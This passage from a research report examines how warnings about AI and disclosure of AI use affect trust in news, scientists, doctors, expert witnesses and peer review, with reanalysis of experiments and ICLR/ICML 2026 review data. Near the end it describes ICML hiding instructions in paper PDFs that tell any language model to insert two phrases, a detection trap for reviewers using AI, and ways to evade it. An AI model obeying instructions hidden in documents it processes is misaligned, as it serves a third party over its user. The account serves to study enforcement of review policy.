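where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and higher shares become positive numbers. A d′ of 0 means that the person calls true and false items fake equally often. A negative c is a lean towards "fake", and a positive c is a lean towards "true".

The table shows a hypothetical reader who at first can barely tell true items from false ones, and who then either watches a frightening video or takes a useful course.

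| Reader | False items called fake | True items called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| After a frightening video | 65% | 55% | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| After a useful course | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

The video and the course change c by the same amount, but only the course improves d′. A lean towards "fake" is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes a problem when people reject more true items without getting better at telling true from false.

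That problem is worse outside the laboratory, where far fewer items are false. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 articles are false. After the video, the reader would catch 26 of them instead of 24, but would also reject 528 true articles instead of 480. In practice, people reject far less than half of what they read. But the rarer false articles are, the more true articles a general increase in suspicion leads people to reject for each extra false one they catch.

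In the Canadian experiment, d′ averaged 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 in the disinformation group, so there was little sign that the video improved judgement. Average c was −0.07 in the control group and −0.22 in the disinformation group, a shift towards "fake". But Tulin and colleagues found no significant difference in either index across all three groups.

This is partly because each person judged only four true and four false items. One changed answer can move H from 75% to 100%, which raises z(H) from 0.67 to 2.33 after the study's small correction for extreme scores. The indexes therefore varied a lot from person to person, which makes a small average shift hard to detect. Comparing three groups at once also made the test less sensitive to a difference between two of them. The published margins of error imply that the gap in c between the control and disinformation groups was about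 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

The odds ratio of 1.16 comes from a different analysis, an ordinary logistic regression on about 7,200 answers. The result was significant, but the regression treats every answer as independent, and a person who calls one item fake is probably more likely to call the next one fake too. The video probably did make people more likely to answer "fake", but the evidence is weaker than the regression suggests.

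### Neutral information about AI, and suspicion without a warning

Of these experiments, Wang and colleagues' comes closest to testing spillover in a written report, and it has the best sample. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. About half saw a label at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label made the article seem less accurate and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for it.

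Before reading the article, a random half of participants read a short passage explaining that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news media had started using it. On average, the passage had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the article was, their interest in the policy, their support for it, or their worry about misinformation.

Spillover is the effect on people who didn't see the AI label, but the average also includes people who did. The published figures imply that the passage lowered the perceived accuracy of the unlabelled article by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of roughly 0.10. A fall of more than 0.15 points, or 4% of the scale, is therefore unlikely. In the Dutch experiment, the alarmist article lowered trust in journalism by 7% of the scale used there. The two results are compatible, because the British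 passage was calm and the neutral Dutch article didn't significantly lower trust either.

Reading the passage also reduced the label's harm to perceived accuracy, from a drop of about 0.24 points to one of about 0.08. Wang and colleagues suggest that the passage made AI seem more normal. There is a similar hint in the Canadian experiment, where people unfamiliar with generative AI were more likely to call news fake. If unfamiliarity causes some of the doubt, it could fade as people get used to AI.

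Participants in the experiment by Adena and colleagues received no warning about AI, yet many mistook a real news photograph for an AI image. This result may overstate their suspicion, because they could answer only "yes" or "no", so those who had no idea had to guess.

The researchers conclude that AI images attract readers who don't notice them and put off readers who do. Their main comparison doesn't establish the first part. It separates people who identified the image correctly from people who didn't. Among those who were wrong, demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points higher with the AI image than with the real photograph. But in this group, the people who saw the AI image thought it was real, and the people who saw the photograph thought it was AI. The gap could therefore simply reflect the difference between people who believed an image was real and people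 who didn't. Among people with the same belief, the image they had actually seen made no systematic difference to demand.

Disliking the outlet could itself have made people suspicious, so the researchers used the randomly assigned label "AI-generated image" to check for this. Adding the label to the AI image made more people believe that the image was AI-generated, and the people it persuaded rated the outlet's quality lower. The effect on demand for the newsletter was too imprecise to be useful. The lower ratings are better evidence that suspicion harms an outlet's reputation, but the label may also have made people doubt the writing. One participant commented, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated".

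### Training people to spot fakes

Some forms of training seem to help people catch fakes without making them doubt genuine material. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans: written tips, the same tips with example images, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI generates images. The lessons improved people's ability to spot AI images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. In earlier studies by other researchers, some lessons had made people doubt real images too.

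In an American experiment that compared warnings with practical tips, the tips also improved people's detection of deepfakes (Huang and Hu, 2025, *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*). Dobber and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "inoculation", which combines a warning with a small dose of the deception it warns about. Inoculation made true information seem slightly more credible. But the studies it covered mostly tested claims on the same topic as the training, so they can't show whether people became more suspicious of information on other topics.

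Such lessons would be harder to design for expert text. Image tips work by pointing to visible errors, such as inconsistent lighting, and a well-written AI report may have no equivalent. Even in video, visible errors aren't always much help. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) found that 1,361 people in Switzerland struggled to identify high-quality deepfakes from the visual features of ten-second clips.

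### How large and lasting the effect is

The next table gives the main results in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scales can be roughly compared. The Dutch and Canadian figures are converted from the published results. The table includes the German quiz at Süddeutsche Zeitung because it was the largest test, although it asked readers to spot AI pictures instead of warning them.

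| Experiment | People compared | What changed | Size of effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobber and colleagues, alarmist article | 222 | Trust in journalism fell | 0.37 |
| Tulin and colleagues, disinformation video | About 600 | Lean towards "fake" grew | 0.16 |
| Ternovski and colleagues, fictional politician | 696 | Belief that a real video was fake rose | 0.5 |
| Ternovski and colleagues, Romney | 1,925 | Belief that a real video was fake rose | 0.2 |
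| Campante and colleagues, picture quiz | 17,199 | Trust in news fell | 0.05 to 0.1 |

The two largest comparisons found smaller effects than two of the three smaller ones. We would expect this if small experiments reach significance mainly when chance exaggerates the effect. The treatments also differed greatly, so sample size can't be the whole explanation. Still, the German result is a better guide than the Dutch one to how much a single reminder about AI lowers trust in the news, at least among people who already trust their newspaper.

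None of these experiments found that warnings made people use genuine sources less. The Dutch participants' plans didn't change, and the German readers visited their newspaper slightly more often. But the Romney experiment shows that a warning can do harm without changing which sources people use, because they may watch a genuine report and not believe it.

It is also unclear whether the effect lasts. The Dutch and Canadian researchers measured only immediate reactions, and the effects that Hoes and colleagues found in the United States had disappeared within a week. That fits Levine's theory that suspicion is temporary. But people hear warnings about AI repeatedly, and a single experiment can't show the effect of years of warnings. If repeated warnings do cause lasting suspicion, the control groups already have it, so comparing them with the warned groups would understate the harm.

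Tulin and colleagues think this may already be happening, because even people who watched no video leaned slightly towards "fake". However, the margin of error for that group includes zero, so the lean could be due to chance. If a new experiment found a smaller effect today, the result would be hard to interpret, because people might have grown used to AI or might already be so suspicious that another warning makes little difference.

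Evidence about images may not apply to text. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* cites a review of 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants that found AI text to be a more immediate and persuasive risk than AI images. It also reports that people find deepfakes less credible than they did a few years ago. People may have become better at spotting deepfakes, or they may doubt all images more. If AI text still persuades people easily, they probably haven't begun to doubt written material in general. The recent LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues also suggests this, since people who were unsure about a post assumed a human had written it.

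Suspicion of text may depend on the setting. In the Airbnb experiment described earlier, distrust arose when people believed that AI and human writing were mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* argues that Amazon is such a setting, because buyers can't verify who wrote a book and could suspect any title. A medical leaflet from a doctor should arouse less suspicion than the same leaflet on an unfamiliar website.

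The two experiments that found spillover from generative AI both date from 2023. They are not fully independent, because they share two authors, Tom Dobber and Christopher Starke of the University of Amsterdam, and recruited participants through the same survey company. No replication of either seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. No known experiment has warned people about AI and then measured their trust in scientists, doctors or expert witnesses.

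The closest evidence on experts comes from Hoes and colleagues, who found that most messages about misinformation left trust in scientists unchanged. Such messages may damage trust in scientists less than trust in journalists, because the public trusts scientists more to begin with and has heard fewer accusations that they publish fake news. But Dobber and colleagues point out that a highly trusted group also has more trust to lose.

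## Do people trust experts less when they use AI, or seem to?

Hearing about AI in general makes people a little more doubtful of the news, perhaps only briefly. Learning that a particular person has used AI has a clearer effect. In most experiments, it lowers people's trust in that person. This disclosure penalty gives experts a reason to hide their use of AI. Readers who know that some experts hide it may start to suspect experts who never used it.

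### The penalty and its explanation

The broadest evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

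Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread their work, or that a human had reviewed what it produced. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Schilke and Reimann think that disclosing AI use makes someone's work seem less legitimate, meaning less like the proper way to do the job. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides this into three concerns. If a toxicologist mentions that ChatGPT helped to write a report, a judge might think that toxicologists don't normally work like this (typicality), that this one avoided the effort (commitment), and that the conclusions may not be the toxicologist's own (authenticity). People raised such concerns in written interviews, and in a later experiment disclosure lowered ratings of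 typicality, commitment and authenticity, along with trust.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty, because researchers can randomly assign disclosure but not what people think about it. Someone may rate the toxicologist's commitment lower because they have already lost trust in the toxicologist.

The penalty also depends on the kind of writing. Nakano and colleagues had their Japanese participants rate an author, then told them that AI had produced some percentage of the text, and had them rate the author again. (AI had written all the texts.) Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, where participants felt that human sincerity and effort were missing. The penalty should be smaller for a toxicology report than for a letter of thanks, since warmth matters less to the report's readers.

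### Journalists and news outlets

When a headline carries an AI label, readers have little else to judge. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) describes two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or AI had written them.

The second experiment tested what people take "AI-generated" to mean. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*, participants became sceptical if they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or if they got no definition, but not if they read that AI had only improved the clarity and style. Without a definition, readers seem to assume that AI did everything.

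This appears to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that even proofreading with AI reduces trust. But Altay and Gilardi's participants judged headlines, while Schilke and Reimann's judged people. Correcting a headline's grammar with AI doesn't make it less accurate, but a person who needed that help may still seem less committed.

People can also trust a text less without thinking it less accurate. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) had 1,483 Americans read an AI-written article about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the investigation of Hunter Biden. Participants who saw an AI label found the article less trustworthy, but no less accurate or fair. Trust fell mostly among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. If the same is true of science, experts would lose trust mostly among the readers who already trust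 them.

Listing the article's sources largely cancelled the loss. Experts can easily add such a list, but it deserves trust only if the sources exist and support the text. Invented references have made that less certain.

The penalty also applies to whole outlets. In *AI in the Newsroom* (Nanz, Binder and Matthes, 2025), 1,261 Germans read about a fictional online news outlet that relied on either generative AI or trained journalists. They trusted the AI outlet less, particularly for political news, and were less willing to put up with its advertisements. But they were willing to pay about as much for it, so stated trust is again a poor guide to what people would spend.

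A small laboratory study suggests that explaining AI use in more detail can lower trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI use, or a detailed paragraph. The paragraph explained what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the detailed version lowered trust and made participants less likely to subscribe, yet about two-thirds of them said they preferred it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust from the one-line version.

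Both kinds of disclosure, especially the detailed one, made participants check the article's sources more often. Prajod and colleagues treat checking as a sign of lower trust, though their interviews suggest that participants checked mainly because they were interested in the topic. In O'Neill's terms, more checking could be an improvement, because readers who check can place their trust better.

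### Scientists

*Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* reports a nationally representative survey of 1,465 people in the UK. While 77% supported public funding for scientific research in general, only 42% supported it when the research involved generative AI. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust both the science and the scientists less if researchers had used generative AI. Support for funding fell most among scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger and female respondents.

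These answers are hard to reconcile with the steady confidence in scientists that Pew found in the United States. By December 2025, most biomedical papers showed signs of AI help, so if people trusted scientists less for using AI, their confidence should already have begun to fall. Perhaps people don't know how common AI use is, and could lose trust in scientists as they find out. Or perhaps they react more strongly to a survey question than they would to a real paper. "Using generative AI during research" could mean anything from correcting grammar to inventing data, and Altay and Gilardi's result suggests that many respondents would imagine something close to full automation.

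### Doctors

The experiments on doctors are better because they compare randomly assigned groups. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw an advertisement for a fictional family doctor. Each advertisement either didn't mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale.

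| Rating | AI not mentioned | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

All the falls were statistically significant but fairly small, between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations. Using AI for paperwork lowered the doctor's perceived trustworthiness almost as much as using it to choose treatments, and the differences between the three uses were not significant. If patients were mainly worried about AI making medical mistakes, paperwork should have mattered much less. The pattern fits Schilke and Reimann's explanation better, although patients may also worry about what happens to their data.

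A second experiment found larger effects. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 1,030 Americans rated doctors whose advertisements said either that they used AI for diagnosis and treatment or that they never did. The published statistics imply that participants rated doctors who used AI about 0.5 standard deviations lower on competence and were nearly 0.6 standard deviations less willing to follow their treatment plans. Participants would also travel less far, wait less time and pay less to see them.

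The comparison group had changed since the first experiment, from doctors who didn't mention AI to doctors who promised never to use it, so part of the gap may come from participants rating doctors higher for making that promise. Participants also rated three doctors each, and averaging their ratings removes some of the random variation, which makes a gap of the same size look larger in standard deviations. The larger gap therefore doesn't mean that people had turned further against AI.

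An advertisement tells a patient very little about a doctor, so one line about AI can strongly affect the patient's opinion. Patients know more about their own doctors. In the focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their own doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI. Some saw it as a sign that the doctor kept up to date. People may not predict their own reactions well, but it makes sense that a long relationship would outweigh a single new fact.

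Other doctors can judge a physician's use of AI more harshly than patients do. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 practising clinicians read about a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 if the physician used no generative AI, 4.99 if they used it only to verify a decision, and 3.79 if it was their main tool for making decisions. The drop was therefore less than half as large when AI was used only for verification. The lower ratings may be partly fair, since a physician who lets AI decide has shown less skill of their own. But they give experts who depend on colleagues for referrals or promotion an extra reason to keep quiet about using AI.

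### Expert witnesses and lawyers

The only known experiment on expert witnesses who use AI is a student project at the University of Lynchburg, *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026). Participants read about a mock trial of a psychopathic defendant and rated the expert witness, then rated the expert again after learning that the expert had used AI. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly. This is weak evidence, because participants who are asked for a second rating after hearing one new fact may guess that the researcher expects a change.

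Judges seem to care how the expert used AI, as the clinicians did. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a federal court in New York refused to exclude an expert who had used a language model to double-check his findings. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) explains that he had written his report first, relying on decades of experience. In *Matter of Weber*, a trust dispute, a New York state court found the testimony of an expert who had used Microsoft Copilot not credible, although nobody had identified a specific AI fabrication in it. The court reached this finding partly because he couldn't remember what he had asked Copilot, according to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*. He also couldn't explain which sources Copilot relies on.

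Research on legal advice has compared lawyers with AI, which doesn't show whether clients trust a lawyer who uses it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) found that people could tell lawyers' advice from AI's better than chance, but still favoured the AI's. Lawyers Weekly's *People prefer AI for legal advice over lawyers, study finds* reports that even participants who knew the source were as willing to follow the AI's advice as the lawyer's.

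### Why some studies find no penalty

The result on legal advice looks like the opposite of a result on medical advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people advice supposedly from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor working with AI. People who thought AI was involved, even alongside a doctor, found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

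The two experiments differ in an important way. All the medical participants read identical advice, so only the label could affect them. The legal participants read different texts, and the AI's was more concise and sounded more sophisticated, which may have made up for any dislike of the source. In general,

change in trust = gain from a better text − disclosure penalty.

Experiments that keep the text the same measure how much trust experts lose when people think they used AI, but not any trust they gain if AI improves their writing. An expert who uses AI well and says so could therefore lose less trust than these experiments suggest, or even gain some.

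*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested how 69 readers with a background in machine learning judged three versions of the same scientific abstract: the human-written original, one edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. The researchers told some readers which was which and asked the others to guess. Overall, readers rated the edited abstracts highest, including for trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones lowest. They still preferred abstracts they believed a human had written, although they couldn't reliably tell which ones those were.

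These readers had the same preference for human authors as everyone else, but editing improved the text enough to outweigh it. They were also an unusually favourable audience, because all of them had used language models and they could judge an abstract in their own field on its merits. A juror would find it harder to judge a toxicology report that way. The edited abstracts were also originally written by human researchers, whereas the fully generated ones, which came last, are closer to what the public seems to imagine when it sees an AI label.

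Persuasion may escape the penalty for a similar reason. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and it made no difference whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author (recounted in Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*). Most participants believed the labels. Readers can weigh an argument about whether colleges should pay student athletes without trusting whoever wrote it. But when a toxicologist says that a dose is safe, a layperson has little to go on except the toxicologist's word, so lost trust should matter more there.

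### Suspicion of honest authors

Readers can lose trust in authors they suspect of using AI, even when those authors didn't use it. Jakesch and colleagues found this with hosts in their 2019 Airbnb experiment and called it the "Replicant Effect". *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes the effect as specific to settings where readers are unsure which texts were written with AI. Most expert writing now appears in such a setting, because experts use AI for some reports and not others, and few disclose which.

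Uncertainty alone may not be enough to lower trust, though. In the LinkedIn experiment, Joos and colleagues didn't mention AI until participants had rated the posts, and participants trusted AI-altered posts about as much as unaltered ones. Jakesch's participants, by contrast, were thinking about AI when they judged the hosts.

Book buyers sometimes bring up AI use unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that 4.4% accused the book of being AI-written. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. It was 5.7% for gardening books and 1.0% for books about programming languages. The study used the reviews that Amazon users had voted most helpful, so it shows what buyers are likely to see but not how often readers in general are suspicious.

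Some of these reviewers had good evidence. Several people independently complained about the same few self-published books, pointing to leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, with no sign that they had evidence a machine wrote it. A dull but honest author can easily be accused this way. Writing about AI may increase the risk because the topic makes readers think of AI-generated text, although books about AI may also be more likely to contain it.

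The share of suspicions that are wrong depends on how common AI text is. Suppose that readers suspect a quarter of honest posts and half of altered ones, as in the LinkedIn experiment. If 100 out of every 1,000 posts were altered, readers would suspect 225 honest posts and 50 altered ones, so 82% of their suspicions would be wrong. If half of all posts were altered, a third would be wrong. In both cases, an honest author would face a one-in-four risk of being suspected, and that risk would rise if the spread of AI text made readers quicker to suspect it.

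False suspicion can do far more harm than a bad review. Akpinar and colleagues describe a PhD student whom the University of Minnesota expelled in early 2025 for allegedly using a language model in an exam. The university relied on faculty members who thought that parts of his answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. The student said he had used AI only to check grammar. Whether or not he was telling the truth, similarity of style is weak evidence. Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' own experiment were highly confident in their judgements, but those judgements were unreliable.

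No known study has counted which authors readers accuse of using AI most often. The book reviews point to authors who write about AI and to self-published ones, who have no established publisher to vouch for them. Detectors may also be especially likely to flag non-native speakers of English, as Schnell pointed out when one labelled his column AI-written. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI help makes writers seem much more likely to be native speakers. Readers who know that an author isn't a native speaker might therefore mistake fluent prose for a sign of AI, when the author has worked hard on it or paid an editor.

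### Disclosing or hiding AI use

An expert who has used AI can say so and pay the disclosure penalty, or hide it and risk being caught. Suppose that AI improves the text enough to raise readers' trust by G, that disclosure costs D, and that exposure by someone else costs E and happens with probability p. The expert's options are then worth:

- writing without AI: 0
- using AI and disclosing it: G − D
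- using AI and hiding it: G − pE

Experts keep more trust on average by hiding AI use than by disclosing it whenever the chance of exposure, p, is less than D/E, where D is the trust lost by disclosing and E is the trust lost if hidden use is exposed. If the gain from using AI, G, is 5 points of trust, D is 10 and E is 20, disclosure leaves the expert 5 points worse off than writing without AI. Hiding it leaves the expert 3 points better off on average if the chance of exposure is 10%, and becomes as bad as disclosure when that chance reaches 50%. These numbers are invented, but an expert who cares only about being trusted has good reason to hide AI use if readers and colleagues rarely detect it.

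There is good evidence that hidden AI help can raise trust. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, British adults wrote short political opinions with and without AI, and other people read them without knowing which were which. Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and much more informative, and thought the people who wrote them were more educated. Additional readers trusted AI-assisted writers more when the AI had made a bigger difference to the impression those writers gave. The writers were ordinary people giving opinions. Trained experts who already write well probably have less to gain, because AI changed weak writing more than strong writing.

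Many authors seem to choose to hide their use of AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon. None of the books in which the researchers detected substantial AI text disclosed it, including some that had reached top sales ranks.

The evidence on E, the trust an expert loses when someone else reveals their AI use, comes mainly from Schilke and Reimann. In their experiments, professionals lost more trust when a third party revealed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Schilke told Ober that exposure is "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". But the participants judged imagined professionals, and no known experiment has measured how much trust a real expert loses when exposed.

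Actual cases don't settle the question, because when an expert's use of AI is exposed, other problems usually come out too. Hancock's declaration contained invented references, and 3M's expert had asked ChatGPT for a particular conclusion, so both would have lost trust even if they had disclosed using AI at the start. Druckenmiller's career seems to have protected his article, but an unknown researcher would probably be judged more harshly.

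Disclosure rules don't remove the dilemma unless someone can enforce them. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty falls on people who comply, even when their work is just as good, which encourages others to hide their AI use. Readers would then see honest experts admit to using AI, while others who used it just as much appeared to have written everything themselves.

The dilemma would ease if people stopped minding AI use. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade, and the evidence on whether familiarity with AI makes people more tolerant is mixed. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it. But in the 2026 experiment on doctors, participants under 45 penalised AI use more than older ones did, and in the UK survey, support for research funding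 fell more among younger people. If younger people use AI more, as Reis and colleagues suggest, they may also know more about its mistakes, and more experience might not make them more forgiving.

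## Does AI text weaken peer review, and trust in it?

Reviewers of scientific papers can hide their use of AI more easily than most experts, because authors rarely learn who reviewed their work. When a scientist submits a paper to a journal, an editor asks a few specialists, usually unpaid, whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Large computer science conferences work similarly, and "area chairs" weigh the reviews of each paper. In that field, a paper at a leading conference can count for as much as one in a journal.

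Outsiders tend to infer that independent experts read a published paper closely and found no serious fault in it. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, credits peer review with making published science trustworthy. But *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter by young geoscientists, cautions that reviewers can judge only the material they receive, within the limits of their expertise, and can't guarantee that a paper is correct.

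Human reviewers were already unreliable before they had language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that researchers had planted. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which reviewers it got.

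AI could make reviews worse, and it could make people trust peer review less, but either could happen without the other. If reviews got worse and nobody outside science noticed, people would trust published papers too much.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them. Pangram, whose detector Russell and colleagues ran on newspapers, judged 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 (21%) to be fully AI-written.

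Shen and Wang (2026) trained a separate detector on reviews from 2021 in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*. It labelled 20% of a sample of ICLR reviews from 2025 as AI-generated. At the journal *Nature Communications*, it flagged 1 of 287 reviews from 2023 and 50 of 406 (12%) from 2025. The AI reviews used in training all came from a single model, so the detector's percentages are rough. But it flagged only 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022, which suggests that false alarms explain little of the rise.

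Some of the AI-written reviews were plainly bad. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model couldn't read the figures. Another team withdrew its paper after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram judged entirely AI-written.

ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. During the review period, ICLR announced that it would not punish anyone based only on an AI detector's result. An area chair first had to find concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

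In a later retrospective, ICLR's organisers said they ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors classified as entirely AI-written. Area chairs could treat this as one sign of poor quality, much as they would a very short review. The organisers said they would drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work.

The organisers also used software to look up every reference in the submitted papers. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference, but let its authors appeal. Altogether, the organisers rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for breaking rules, though they don't say how many of these had invented references.

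The organisers concluded that the accepted papers reflected "ICLR's established standards". But they were judging their own work, and they didn't say how many reviews the detectors had flagged or how many of those were poor. A leak of authors' and reviewers' names had also disrupted the process, and some reviewers then faced threats and pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored the earlier scores and brought in new area chairs, whose decisions followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in previous years. This suggests that the new area chairs used the scores in the normal way, but it doesn't show that the scores were sound.

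Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a possible weakness in the AI-written reviews, whose scores matched acceptance decisions less closely than human reviewers' scores did. They studied 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-written review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score from human reviewers about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI-written reviews and 50% for guessing. However, the comparison is biased towards the human reviews. Most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI-written ones, and an average of several scores is more stable. Area chairs also relied on the human reviews when deciding which papers to accept.

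### The experiment at ICML 2026

Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, in which reviewers worked under one of two policies. The first banned language models entirely. The second let them use AI to understand a paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

For 29% of the 23,918 papers in the main part of the conference, the authors insisted on the ban. The other 16,877 papers could have reviewers under either policy, and the researchers moved a random tenth of these to the ban. The table compares that tenth with the rest of the 16,877.

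| Outcome | AI banned (1,686 papers) | Limited use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and quality were clearly more than chance, and both were small. Controlling for length removed half of the quality difference. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

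Some papers in the second group still had reviewers who were following the ban, which makes the comparison less clear. So Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned a policy to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either one. On the 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the groups' average scores differed by only 0.002 points. Reviews were again slightly longer when limited AI use was allowed, but area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

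These results describe the effect of a policy, and many reviewers didn't follow theirs. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as having it identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Pangram's results suggest even more reviewers broke the ban. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, it classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy.

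If the policy affected scores only by changing how many reviewers used AI, then

effect of AI use ≈ effect of the policy / difference in AI use.

The margin of error for the policy's effect on scores was about 0.07 points. By Pangram's figures, AI use differed by only 13 percentage points between the two groups, so AI could have raised or lowered scores by about half a point on the six-point scale (0.07/0.13) without the experiment detecting it. By the survey's figures, the difference in AI use was 69 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed an effect of at most about 0.1 points. The true limit is uncertain because Pangram may have counted reviews that people only polished with AI, and the survey relied on volunteers to admit breaking the rules.

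Even if every reviewer had complied, the experiment couldn't have measured the effect of AI-written reviews, because neither policy allowed them. Reviewers who used AI most often reported using it to polish their own text (74%) and to understand the paper (67%). Similar acceptance rates also don't show that reviewers chose equally well, since two groups could each accept 27% of papers even if one chose much better papers than the other.

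The ban was hard to enforce. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the model's answer into a review would be caught. About 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both phrases. The organisers identified 398 offenders who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of those papers. But reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the model's answer or copying only part of the paper into a chatbot, which may be why the hidden phrases revealed far fewer violations than the survey and Pangram suggest.

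### Whether AI can improve reviews

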